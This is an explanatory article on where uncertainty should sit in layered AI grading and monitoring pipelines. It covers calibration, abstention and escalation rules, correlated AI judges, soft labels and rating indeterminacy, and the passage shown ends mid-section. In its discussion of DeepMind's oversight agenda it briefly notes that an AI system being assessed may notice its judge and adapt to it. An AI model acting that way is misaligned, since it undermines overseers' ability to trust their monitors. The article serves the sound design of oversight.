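# Where uncertainty should sit in layered AI oversight and grading pipelines

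## How a grading pipeline handles doubt

Developers of AI systems have to grade far more outputs than people can read. They do it during training, to decide which behaviour to reinforce, and after release, to catch harmful answers before users see them. Much of this grading is done in layers. People label a sample of outputs, a model scores the rest, a stronger model or a person reviews some of the scores, and a final step acts on the result. The right verdict can be unclear at any layer. The layer can then commit, returning one verdict with no sign of doubt, or it can pass the doubt on in some form. The choice affects how many mistakes remain at the end and how much the developer spends to catch them.

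### One answer's path through the layers

Suppose a chatbot has drafted two answers to a question about combining two medicines, and a human rater picks the better one. Thousands of such picks train a reward model to score new outputs, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into scores. Some developers skip this training and prompt a general language model, called an AI judge, to do the grading. When the score looks doubtful, the pipeline can escalate the answer to a more expensive judge or to a pharmacist. After grading, a training step may make the chatbot more likely to write that way again, a filter may block the answer, or a benchmark may count it as a pass.

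That last step must produce a decision. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), points out that even doing nothing is not always safe. If a monitor stops a program from driving a car into a wall, something else still has to steer the car.

The pipeline loses most of a human rater's doubt as soon as it records their preference. Shah and colleagues note that one comparison gives at most one bit of information, or slightly more if raters may declare a draw, however much thought went into it. A rater who found the two drafts nearly identical and a rater who found one of them dangerous submit the same label.

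A layer has four ways to send more than a bare verdict. It can abstain, which signals doubt but not which way the layer leans. It can attach a confidence, such as a probability of 0.6 that draft A is better, which keeps both the lean and its strength. It can use a finer scale, with options like "slightly better". This helps, but it mixes up the size of a difference with the rater's certainty about it, since a rater may be certain that a difference is small or have only a vague impression of a large one. Or the layer can return a set of acceptable answers.

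Sets need care because two different kinds look alike. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), an AI judge produces a shortlist that very probably contains the response people prefer. It names a single winner only when a statistical test certifies the choice, and otherwise abstains or escalates. Only one entry on the shortlist is right and the judge cannot determine which, so further review can usefully shrink the list. A response set holds all the options that a rater considers reasonable. Every entry in it is right, so shrinking it discards correct answers.

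### Measuring doubt

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the verdicts are right. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts. Suppose a judge returns 60 verdicts at 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 verdicts at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first bin holds 60% of the verdicts and has a gap of 0.1, and the second has no gap, so the error is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

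Language models often do much worse than that. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose legal holdings for 1,000 test items and stated its confidence each time. When none of the listed holdings was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error was 0.29.

A judge's calibration error depends on the items as well as on the judge. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges to state their confidence on several datasets. For a judge built on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen, the error was 0.11 on questions with checkable answers, 0.19 on human preferences and 0.03 on RewardBench, an easier benchmark. They attribute the low error on RewardBench to its easy items, because an overconfident judge looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right.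 A low error on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the judge will be well calibrated on another.

Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge that is right 70% of the time and attaches 0.7 confidence to every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for choosing which items to review. A judge with the same accuracy that attaches 0.99 to every right verdict and 0.98 to every wrong one has a calibration error of about 0.29 and an AUROC of 1. Its confidence is ideal for choosing items to review, provided that somebody finds the cut-off.

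GPT-6 Luna's confidence had a little of this quality. Abstaining when confidence was below 0.90 cut its wrong picks to about the same level as a veto by a specialised decision model, but finding such a threshold takes labelled data. Correcting confidence scores does little for a judge whose scores poorly separate right answers from wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that monotone recalibration, which adjusts confidence scores while keeping their order, barely improves a model's choice of when to abstain.

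For a grader that may abstain, coverage is the share of items on which it gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. A judge that gives verdicts on 80 of 100 answers and gets 4 of them wrong has a coverage of 0.8 and a selective risk of 0.05. Rabanser and Papernot also work out the best tradeoff between coverage and accuracy that any grader could achieve. A judge with 80% overall accuracy and perfect discrimination between its right and wrong verdicts could make no errors at 80% coverage. At 90% coverage, its accuracy would be 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%.

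Selective risk can make a pipeline look better than it is, because it excludes the items on which the judge abstained. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets thresholds that keep an AI judge's selective risk under a chosen limit and flags the remaining items for human review. But the experiments include no human reviewers, so the calculation leaves out the cost of handling the flagged items and the errors people would make on them.

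Whether those items are worth anyone's time depends on the source of the doubt. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a grader's own lack of knowledge or data, as when a judge cannot tell whether two medicines interact but a pharmacist could. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty is doubt that better graders would share. If 60% of people find a joke offensive and 40% do not, even a perfect judge of public opinion cannot give a single verdict. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) lists ambiguous inputs and conflicting annotations as typical causes of irreducible uncertainty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes a similar distinction between ambiguity rejection, where a model abstains because the right label is unclear, and novelty rejection, where it abstains because the item resembles little in its training data.

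The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their names suggest. A coin toss is the textbook case of irreducible chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. Similarly, asking the user what they meant removes the ambiguity in a request. The definitions also conflict. *Position* (2025), a critique of this vocabulary as applied to language-model agents, considers a belief split between two extreme hypotheses. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if the term means disagreement between hypotheses, but below the maximum if the term means something that shrinks as hypotheses are ruled out. For a pipeline, a cruder test can be enough, such as whether the next available grader would do better on the item.

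### When an item is worth escalating

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for a judge that may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong verdict carries a loss of 1, a review carries a loss of c, and the reviewer is always right. If a verdict has probability p of being right, committing to it has an expected loss of 1 − p, while escalating has a loss of c. The judge should therefore commit only when p is at least 1 − c (at exactly 1 − c, the losses are equal). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this out for two options with c = 0.2. The judge passes an answer when the probability of "pass" is above 0.8, fails it when that probability is below 0.2, and escalates it otherwise. For more than two options, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) applies the same test to the most probable one and lets c vary from item to item.

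Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability, so calibration does matter here. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections.

Its other assumption, the infallible reviewer, is harder to defend. Let q be the probability that the reviewer gets this particular item right, and let a wrong verdict cost L. Committing now costs (1 − p)L, and escalating costs (1 − q)L + c. Escalation pays only if

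(q − p) × L > c,

that is, if the gain in accuracy on that item, times the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the review. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the result for a pair of models, with L set to 1.

To see how much the reviewer matters, suppose a well-calibrated judge has a confidence of 0.95 on 70% of its items and 0.6 on the other 30%. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.1, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.9 and escalates the less confident 30%.

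| Policy | Cost per item |
|---|---|
| Commit on everything | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.155 |
| Escalate the doubtful items, reviewer always right | 0.035 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.065 |
| Escalate them, reviewer right on 75% | 0.035 + 0.3 × (0.25 + 0.1) = 0.14 |
| Escalate them, reviewer right on 60% | 0.035 + 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.185 |

Most of the benefit is gone once the reviewer's accuracy drops to 75%, and below 70% the pipeline would do better without review. At these prices, the confident items are never worth sending to the reviewer, since even a perfect reviewer could gain only 0.05 on each. If a developer raises the cost of an error to 10, as it might for dangerous answers, reviewing them can be worthwhile, because a reviewer who lifts accuracy from 0.95 to 0.97 saves 0.2 per item, twice the price of the review.

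Many pipelines escalate on low confidence alone. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this is optimal when the reviewer is equally accurate on every item, but can perform badly when the reviewer's accuracy varies. For example, a judge might have a confidence of 0.6 on two answers, one about code and one about poetry, while the reviewer is right 95% of the time on code and 50% on poetry. The gain from escalating is 0.35 for the code answer and −0.1 for the poetry answer, yet a threshold on the judge's confidence treats them alike. Escalating on low confidence also wastes the reviewer's effort on items with essentially random labels, because the judge has low confidence on them and the reviewer does no better.

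In practice, nobody knows q before the review. Jitkrittum and colleagues use items that both graders have already labelled to train a small additional model that estimates the gain. This estimate can become outdated. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) adapts the rule to an expert whose reliability changes over time, which would suit a reviewer who tires during a shift. For a choice among several reviewers, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) includes a separate consultation fee for each expert and a further fee for any outside information the expert receives.

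### What early rounding loses

Chow's rule depends only on whether confidence clears a threshold, so with c = 0.2, confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A layer can therefore round its confidence to a verdict without loss if the only later step is a single decision with a known threshold. Rounding becomes a problem when a later layer has to combine several reports.

Suppose three graders assess whether an answer passes. Beforehand, pass and fail are equally likely, and the graders are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true verdict, one grader's report carries no information about another's. They put the probability of a pass at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. If the pipeline rounds each probability to a verdict, the answer passes by two votes to one.

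A pipeline can instead combine the probabilities by converting each to odds, p / (1 − p). With an even prior, these odds measure the strength of each grader's evidence, and if the evidence is independent, the odds can be multiplied: 1.22 × 1.22 × 0.053 is about 0.079, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.07. The combined odds are nearly 13 to 1 against an answer that the majority passed, because the two graders in favor barely had an opinion and the third was almost sure the answer was wrong.

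No later layer can correct this using only the votes, because reports of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.45 also round to two votes against one but combine to a probability above 0.99.

The multiplication is reliable only if each grader is well calibrated and their evidence is independent. If the grader who reported 0.05 was overconfident and should have reported 0.40, the combined probability should have been about 0.50, so the overconfidence turned a toss-up into a near-certain fail. Three graders who each report 0.8 combine to 0.98 if their evidence is independent, but if they are copies of one another, the combined probability should still be 0.8.

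AI judges tend to make the same errors, so a panel of them provides less evidence than the same number of independent judges would. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges on the same items. The effective number of judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Using better judges did not reduce the correlation. Three leading models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate on the same kind of test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

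Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models that judged how one sentence bears on another. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of that shortfall may not be ordinary error, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer, on items where people often disagree. Shared errors hurt majority votes as much as they hurt multiplied probabilities, so they are not a reason to round. But whoever combines the reports needs some trusted labels to measure how much their errors overlap.

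### Which grader may ask for help

In the Google DeepMind report, Shah and colleagues use "judge" for an AI model that grades at scale with relatively few resources, either to supply rewards during training or to monitor outputs after release. Amplified oversight takes more resources. It is a family of methods in which AI systems help people grade work they could not assess unaided. In debate, for example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, and a human weighs those flaws. The aim is to grade an output as well as a person would if they understood all the reasons behind it and had unlimited time to reflect.

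The judge will often be weaker than the system it grades, so Shah and colleagues want it to seek further guidance when it is unsure. They treat this as what separates such a judge from amplified oversight, which "must instead reliably produce an overall judgment". For monitoring, they suggest a first filter that uses few resources, misses very little and raises many false alarms, followed by graders that are progressively more precise and use more resources.

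Shah and colleagues ask for a judge to be calibrated against the most reliable oversight signal available. A confidence of 0.8 then means an 80% chance that amplified oversight would agree with the judge, which is different from an 80% chance that the judge is correct. If amplified oversight has a blind spot, a perfectly calibrated judge will reproduce it.

The position comes from a research agenda and has no experiment behind it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that language models report their uncertainty unevenly, and that a system being assessed may notice the judge and adapt to it. They also expect more questions on which people themselves are very uncertain. For those questions, "an overall judgment" can presumably be a probability instead of a yes or no. For example, the top layer could report a 0.6 probability of harm, and the step that blocks or releases the output could apply its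 own threshold.

### The case for forcing a choice

An older argument against ever letting graders abstain is that people who may answer "unsure" will do so too readily and withhold information that a forced choice would have drawn out.

*On Small Differences in Sensation* (Peirce and Jastrow, 1885) is the classic evidence that answers that feel like guesses can still carry information. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow took turns as the subject. A modified post-office scale pressed on the subject's fingertip, and the pressure changed slightly. He had to say which of the two pressures was greater and rate his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant he had no preference, "so that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". Across the three series for which they broke down the results, the two men gave 3,389 answers at zero confidence, and about two thirds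 were right. If they had been allowed to answer "unsure" instead, that information would have been lost. Combining such answers can improve accuracy, since three independent graders who are each right two times in three reach 74% by majority vote.

The result comes from two subjects, who also wrote the paper, and from a task that suits the argument because the pressures always differed, so every trial had a right answer and a faint signal to detect. When two drafts are equally good, there is no right answer or signal, and a forced choice between them produces noise that looks exactly like a preference. Survey researchers disagree in the same way about "don't know" options. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, found that leaving the option out did not make answers worse. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public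 opinion from surveys*, found signs that poorly informed people guess on some issues when it is left out.

A pipeline can force a choice and still record the doubt, as Peirce and Jastrow did. They found that average confidence roughly followed the logarithm of the odds of being right, the same odds that multiply in the three-grader example. *The Psychophysics of Movement*, a text from the same experimental tradition, also recommends recording how confident observers feel instead of letting them answer "doubtful". It warns that some observers are confident only when they are right and others are often confident when they are wrong, which applies equally to AI judges.

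## Human annotation with forced comparisons, rating scales and "don't know" options

Human raters are usually the first layer of a grading pipeline, and the question format limits what they can report. Discussions of annotation often merge two separate design choices: whether each rater has to commit to an answer, and whether the label pooled from several raters stays graded. A developer can force every rater to choose and still get a graded label, for example by recording the share of raters who chose each answer. A developer can also let raters express doubt and then discard it by rounding the pooled label to a single answer.

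### What a vote of six to four contains

Suppose ten raters must each say whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable, and six say yes. A soft label keeps the split by recording the vote as 0.6. Majority voting reduces it to "acceptable", the same label a unanimous vote would produce, and so discards the fact that four of the ten raters said no.

Networks that sort items into categories usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for a label y and a predicted probability p is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p). With the soft label y = 0.6, the loss is lowest at p = 0.6, but with the majority label y = 1, it keeps falling as p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, the loss is 1.85 under the soft label and 0.01 under the majority label, so training on majority labels pushes the network to be more certain than the raters were.

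A majority label can also change with the choice of panel. If 60% of a large population would accept the answer, a random panel of ten has a 17% chance of rejecting it and a 20% chance of a tie. The soft label varies too, but one changed vote moves it by only 0.1. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a growing body of language research that objects to majority labels because they can discard meaningful structure.

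Developers can get soft labels by pooling ordinary votes or by asking annotators for probabilities, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes. The results can differ a lot, because votes show only how far raters disagree with each other, while probabilities also record each rater's own doubt. Here are two panels of ten, with each rater's probability that the answer is acceptable:

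| | Six raters at 0.95, four at 0.05 | All ten raters at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced votes | 6 to 4 | 10 to 0 |
| Majority label | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Soft label from votes | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average probability | 0.59 | 0.6 |

Forced votes preserve the firm disagreement in the left panel but erase the shared doubt in the right one. Averaging the probabilities keeps the doubt but makes the two panels look alike. A pipeline that has to decide whether more information would help should therefore keep the individual reports. In real panels, ten people who each feel about 60% sure will not all vote the same way, because their impressions vary a little, so a large number of forced votes recovers some of the shared doubt.

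### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling requires every rater to choose, yet still produces finely graded labels. The rater sees a small set of items, usually four, and picks the ones with the most and the least of some quality. Those two picks settle five of the six pairs. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C is unknown. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst. If an item appears 80 times and is picked as best 44 times and as worst 4 times, it scores 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1.

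*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compares best-worst scaling with an ordinary rating scale. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. On the rating scale, which ran from −4 to 4, 20 people rated each term. For best-worst scaling, ten people judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, and each term appeared in eight sets. Each method used the same number of annotations, about 64,000.

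Nobody knows the true positivity of a word, so the researchers measured whether each method gave the same ranking twice. They split each method's annotations at random into two halves, scored the terms separately from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation over 100 splits, called split-half reliability, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three annotations per term in each half, while the rating scale needed ten.

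The rating scale did much worse on awkward phrases. For 83 positive phrases that contained a negation, such as "nothing wrong", its reliability was 0.17, against 0.79 for best-worst scaling. When raters saw the same term again, a few minutes to a few days later, they changed their rating 37% of the time, by 1.27 points on average. Deciding that "nothing wrong" is more positive than "terrible" is presumably easier than deciding how many points it deserves.

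These results favour best-worst scaling for ranking, with some limits. High split-half reliability does not guarantee accuracy, because both halves of the annotations can share the same bias. Each best-worst question also requires the rater to read four items and make two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure this extra effort, so equal numbers of annotations may involve unequal amounts of work. The method also does not always produce high reliability. In *SemRel2024* (2024), which used it to score how closely pairs of sentences were related in 13 languages, split-half reliability ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across the datasets. Where developers need direct ratings, a simple format may be enough. In *Baby Bear* (2024), which compared rating interfaces for sentiment, a single slider and a single ordinal scale gave the most consistent rankings, and the slider was the quickest overall.

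The scores are also purely relative. If all four chatbot answers in a set are dangerous, a rater still has to call one the best. A filter that blocks dangerous answers needs a fixed standard, which comparisons alone cannot provide.

More important for a pipeline, the final score shows where an item falls on the scale but not how much raters disagreed about it. An item scores 0 if half the raters call it best and half call it worst, but also if nobody ever picks it as either. The raw choices show which item is highly contested and which is plainly average, but this difference is lost in the score that the next layer receives.

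### Asking each annotator for probabilities

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, instead let individual annotators express their doubt. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, such as trucks, frogs and airplanes. Earlier researchers had produced soft labels for its test images by pooling single forced choices from about 51 people per image. Collins and colleagues point out that such pooling can miss annotators' doubt, because if every annotator is 51% sure of one category and 49% sure of another, they all vote for the first.

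The researchers recruited 248 people to label 1,000 images, most of which they picked because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. For each image, annotators named the most probable category and gave it a probability. They could add a second category with its own probability, and they marked any categories the image definitely did not show. If someone answered 70% truck and 20% automobile, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories the person had not ruled out. They then averaged the labels of about six annotators per image.

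The resulting labels were similar to the pooled votes but not identical. The two methods had a correlation of 0.60 in how widely they spread probability over the categories. For training, though, labels from six annotators worked about as well as labels from 51. The researchers trained three kinds of network on 7,000 images, changing the labels of only 900. They then tested the networks on 3,000 other images against the earlier pooled votes. Lower is better in every column, and the last column gives the loss on images subtly altered to mislead the network.

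| Labels for the 900 images | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original single labels | 2.026 | 0.277 | 15.5 |
| Equal probability for all categories | 1.599 | 0.203 | 10.2 |
| Votes from about 51 annotators | 1.325 | 0.201 | 8.8 |
| Probabilities from about 6 annotators | 1.369 | 0.203 | 8.9 |

The labels in the second row contain no information about the image, yet they improved calibration as much as the human labels did, so part of the gain came simply from making the networks less confident. The lower cross-entropy is better evidence that human uncertainty helps, because cross-entropy depends on which alternatives the network assigns probability to.

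Using fewer annotators took more time overall, because giving probabilities took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a forced choice. Six sets of probabilities therefore took about 192 seconds, and 51 forced choices about 92. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of their method is unclear when measured by time. It makes more sense when annotators are scarce, as with medical specialists. With only one annotator per image, networks trained on probabilities had a loss under attack of 12.6, compared with 19.2 for networks trained on a forced choice.

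Much of the benefit may not require percentages. The researchers also built labels that ignored them and split the probability evenly between each annotator's top two categories. Naming two plausible categories is close to giving a response set. When they trained on one annotator's label at a time, this change raised cross-entropy from 1.281 to 1.300, well within the margin of error, and calibration was no worse. They estimate that collecting the top two categories from six people would take 77 seconds, less time than collecting the 51 forced choices, though this assumes that every part of the form takes equally long to fill in.

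People also mean different things by the same number. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) argues that annotators often struggle to assign accurate probabilities. *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset of reactions to rumours on social media, collects each annotator's second choice and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. One of its methods for pooling these answers adjusts each annotator's confidence by how often they agree with the others. This can correct for habitual overconfidence, but it risks discounting a rater who disagrees with the others and is right.

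Comparisons with single labels are also hard to interpret because new annotators sometimes correct mistakes in the original labels, which would improve training even if nobody recorded any doubt. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of corrections from the effect of recorded doubt. They showed images of digits to 480 people, about six per image, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. They then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. The majority and soft labels had the same leading digit, so any difference in results between those two came from the gradation in the soft labels.

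LeNet, a small image network, was tested on handwritten digits that annotators disagreed about. Switching to the new majority labels lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and switching from those to soft labels raised it by 2.9 points. On computer-generated digits designed to be ambiguous, each switch added 4.4 points. The effect on the networks' probabilities was larger. When soft labels replaced majority labels, the mismatch between the networks' predictions and the annotators' distribution (Kullback-Leibler divergence) fell from 1.66 to 0.67 on the disputed handwritten digits. Counting "unsure" as a full "yes" or as half of one made little difference.

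This is fairly direct evidence against rounding when pooling, since the annotators gave the same answers in both cases. However, it comes from simple images and small networks, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming similar results for language.

### What people do with "don't know"

Some survey researchers attribute the overuse of "no opinion" options to satisficing, meaning that people settle for a good-enough answer instead of doing the work a careful one requires. The opposing view is that people choose the option because they really have no opinion, and that they will make one up if it isn't offered.

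Krosnick and colleagues tested these views with nine experiments in three household surveys. The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose the "don't know" option. That fits both explanations, since less educated people might find the questions more tiring or know less about the topics. The quality of the remaining answers was a better test. If the option removed made-up opinions, those answers should have been more consistent over time and should have changed more sensibly when the question changed. However, the option reduced the number of answers without measurably improving them.

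The interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. Elkjær and Wlezien ran their experiment online with 4,810 Americans, who answered questions on eight policies. People chose "don't know" or skipped the question 15% of the time when the form offered "don't know". When it did not, they could still skip, but did so only 10 times in 19,240. Letting people skip a question without telling them they can is therefore a poor substitute for offering "don't know". One participant wrote to the researchers that their response to a question about the estate tax was "forced and therefore invalid".

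Across all participants, offering a "don't know" option shifted the balance among those who gave an opinion by only about one percentage point on average. The shift was not statistically significant, much as Krosnick and colleagues would predict. But on some issues the option made more difference among people who knew little about politics. On the estate tax, they split almost evenly when they had to choose. When they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. The even split looks like guessing, although the pattern did not appear on three of the eight policies.

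Guessing distorts a soft label in a way that is hard to notice. If 60 out of 100 raters have a view on an answer and 45 of them approve of it, approval among those 60 is 75%. If the other 40 have to choose and do so at random, approval among all 100 drops to 65%. Uncertainty that better-informed raters could resolve then looks like real disagreement.

Removing the "don't know" option does not make lazy or tired raters work harder, because they can still pick the first option. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which applies survey research to data labelling, notes that people may even give incorrect answers to shorten a survey.

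Annotators are probably more likely to abstain out of laziness when abstaining saves them more work. In the digit experiment, "unsure" took as many clicks as "yes", and annotators still had to consider the other nine digits. Pavlovic and colleagues argue that the "unsure" option does not encourage satisficing, but they cite earlier survey research and did not test a version without the option.

What happens to the abstentions matters as much. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a check of 400,000 scanned documents, in which annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each document fitted its assigned category. The project lead reviewed every "no", every "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers, partly to find category definitions that needed revision. If the review could not settle a case, the researchers reported it separately and counted it as neither correct nor wrong.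 The annotators' doubt thus determined part of what the next layer reviewed, and some of it remained in the final result. Checking a sample of the "yes" answers can also catch some confident errors.

### The same formats on model outputs

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), the closest recent counterpart to Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment, compared three ways of grading: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking them in two translations side by side, and ranking the two. Both side-by-side methods increased agreement between annotators. Ranking alone was efficient but produced more ties, which made it worse at picking up subtle differences. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) used best-worst scaling, with 718 sets of four sentences, to score how intense praise was and then tested language models' ratings against those scores.

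Forced comparisons do not suit every quality. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports a pilot in which annotators chose the more reasonable of two replies. They struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently, apparently because they saw reasonableness as something a reply either has or lacks. The researchers switched to a yes-or-no question and collected five judgments per reply. Each answer was cruder, but the five can still be combined into a graded label.

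Annotators given a finer scale may still use mostly its endpoints. In the pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains models to ask research questions, annotators rated questions from 1 to 5, and more than 85% of the ratings were either 1 or 5. Finer scales can also mix degree with doubt. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the instructions let annotators use fractional scores to express either.

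Letting annotators mark ties can change their measured agreement with an AI judge. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared 96 pairs of conversations with AI assistants and marked 39 pairs as equally good. In the other 57, their preference matched an AI judge's ranking 41 times, or 72%. If they had been forced to choose and had picked randomly on the 39 tied pairs, the expected agreement would have fallen to about 63%, with no change in the judge. But if they had faint leanings, like Peirce and Jastrow's subjects, forced answers would have shown whether the judge's rankings matched those leanings. Asking annotators which conversation they leaned towards after each tie would have kept the 72% figure and also collected this evidence.

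## Toxicity ratings when more than one answer is reasonable

The annotators who marked 39 pairs of conversations as equally good could do so because their form allowed ties. Many rating tasks allow only "yes" or "no", even when a careful rater could defend both answers. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rater deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and answer no. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. A rater who knows both meanings has no good way to choose between the two answers.

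Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two reasons an item can have more than one correct answer, a condition they now call rating indeterminacy. A task is ambiguous if it leaves out information that would settle how to read it, as with the remark about William. It is vague if it does not specify where to draw a line, such as how rude a comment has to be before it counts as toxic. More context or a tighter definition might remove the indeterminacy, but more knowledgeable raters would not.

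Indeterminacy makes ordinary accuracy scores too low. Evaluators usually pool the human ratings into one "gold" label per item and mark every other answer wrong. In the 2024 framework, an answer is right if it belongs to the item's valid response set, which contains every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable reading of the task. Suppose the gold label is always valid, a model matches it on 80 of 100 items, and the evaluators estimate that 15 of the items are indeterminate. As many as 15 of the 20 apparent errors could then be valid answers, so the model's true accuracy lies between 80% and 95%. If the evaluators also know which items are indeterminate, and only six of the errors fall on them, the upper limit drops to 86%. Under the framework, evaluators can look for indeterminate items by checking for low agreement among raters, though that would also pick up items where raters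 were careless.

This scoring is too generous for choosing a toxicity filter, because it accepts both "toxic" and "not toxic" for the same comment. A follow-up by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, contrasts forced choice, which asks raters for the one option that best applies, with response-set elicitation, which asks them to "select ALL options that could reasonably apply". It counts how many raters include each answer in their response sets. The researchers argue that developers should choose the AI judge whose response sets best match people's. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat arguable comments, instead of defaulting to the answer the raters happened to favor.

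### From a response set to a single vote

Guerdan and colleagues model a forced-choice vote in three steps. Each rater starts with a stable response set, meaning the answers they would consider reasonable if they made no mistakes. Rater error, such as a lapse of attention, can turn this into a different set. The rater then picks one answer from the set that results. Across all the raters of an item, this gives

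O = F(Eθ),

where θ is the share of raters with each stable response set, E holds the probabilities that error turns one set into another, F holds the probabilities of choosing each option from each set, and O is the share of votes each option receives.

Suppose the raters of a comment have the stable response sets in the first row below. One in ten raters who accept only "not toxic" misreads the comment and accepts only "toxic" instead. Raters who accept both answers vote "toxic" 20% of the time.

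| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable response sets (θ) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| After rater error (Eθ) | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Chance of voting "toxic" (from F) | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The share voting "toxic" is 0.29 × 1 + 0.36 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.36, but 60% of the raters had a stable response set that included "toxic". A soft label made from the votes would record only the 0.36.

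Without the misreadings, the vote would be 32% to 68%. The same vote could come from raters who never accept both answers, if 32% accept only one and 68% accept only the other. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, the response sets can be inferred from votes only if the form has a separate option for every possible set. A yes-or-no question has two options but three possible sets (only yes, only no, or both), so infinitely many mixtures of response sets fit the same votes, and recruiting more raters does not narrow them down.

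The missing quantity, which the researchers call β, is the probability that a rater who voted "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If o is the share of "toxic" votes and nobody makes errors, the share of raters who accept "toxic" is o + β(1 − o). In the example, 28 of every 68 "not toxic" voters accept both answers, so β is 0.41 and the formula gives 0.32 + 0.41 × 0.68 = 0.60.

### How a judge can match the votes and fail as a filter

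Suppose a developer has to choose between two AI judges for this comment and runs each many times. The table leaves out rater error.

| | Human raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 25% | 32% | 25% |
| Accept only "not toxic" | 40% | 68% | 40% |
| Accept both | 35% | 0% | 35% |
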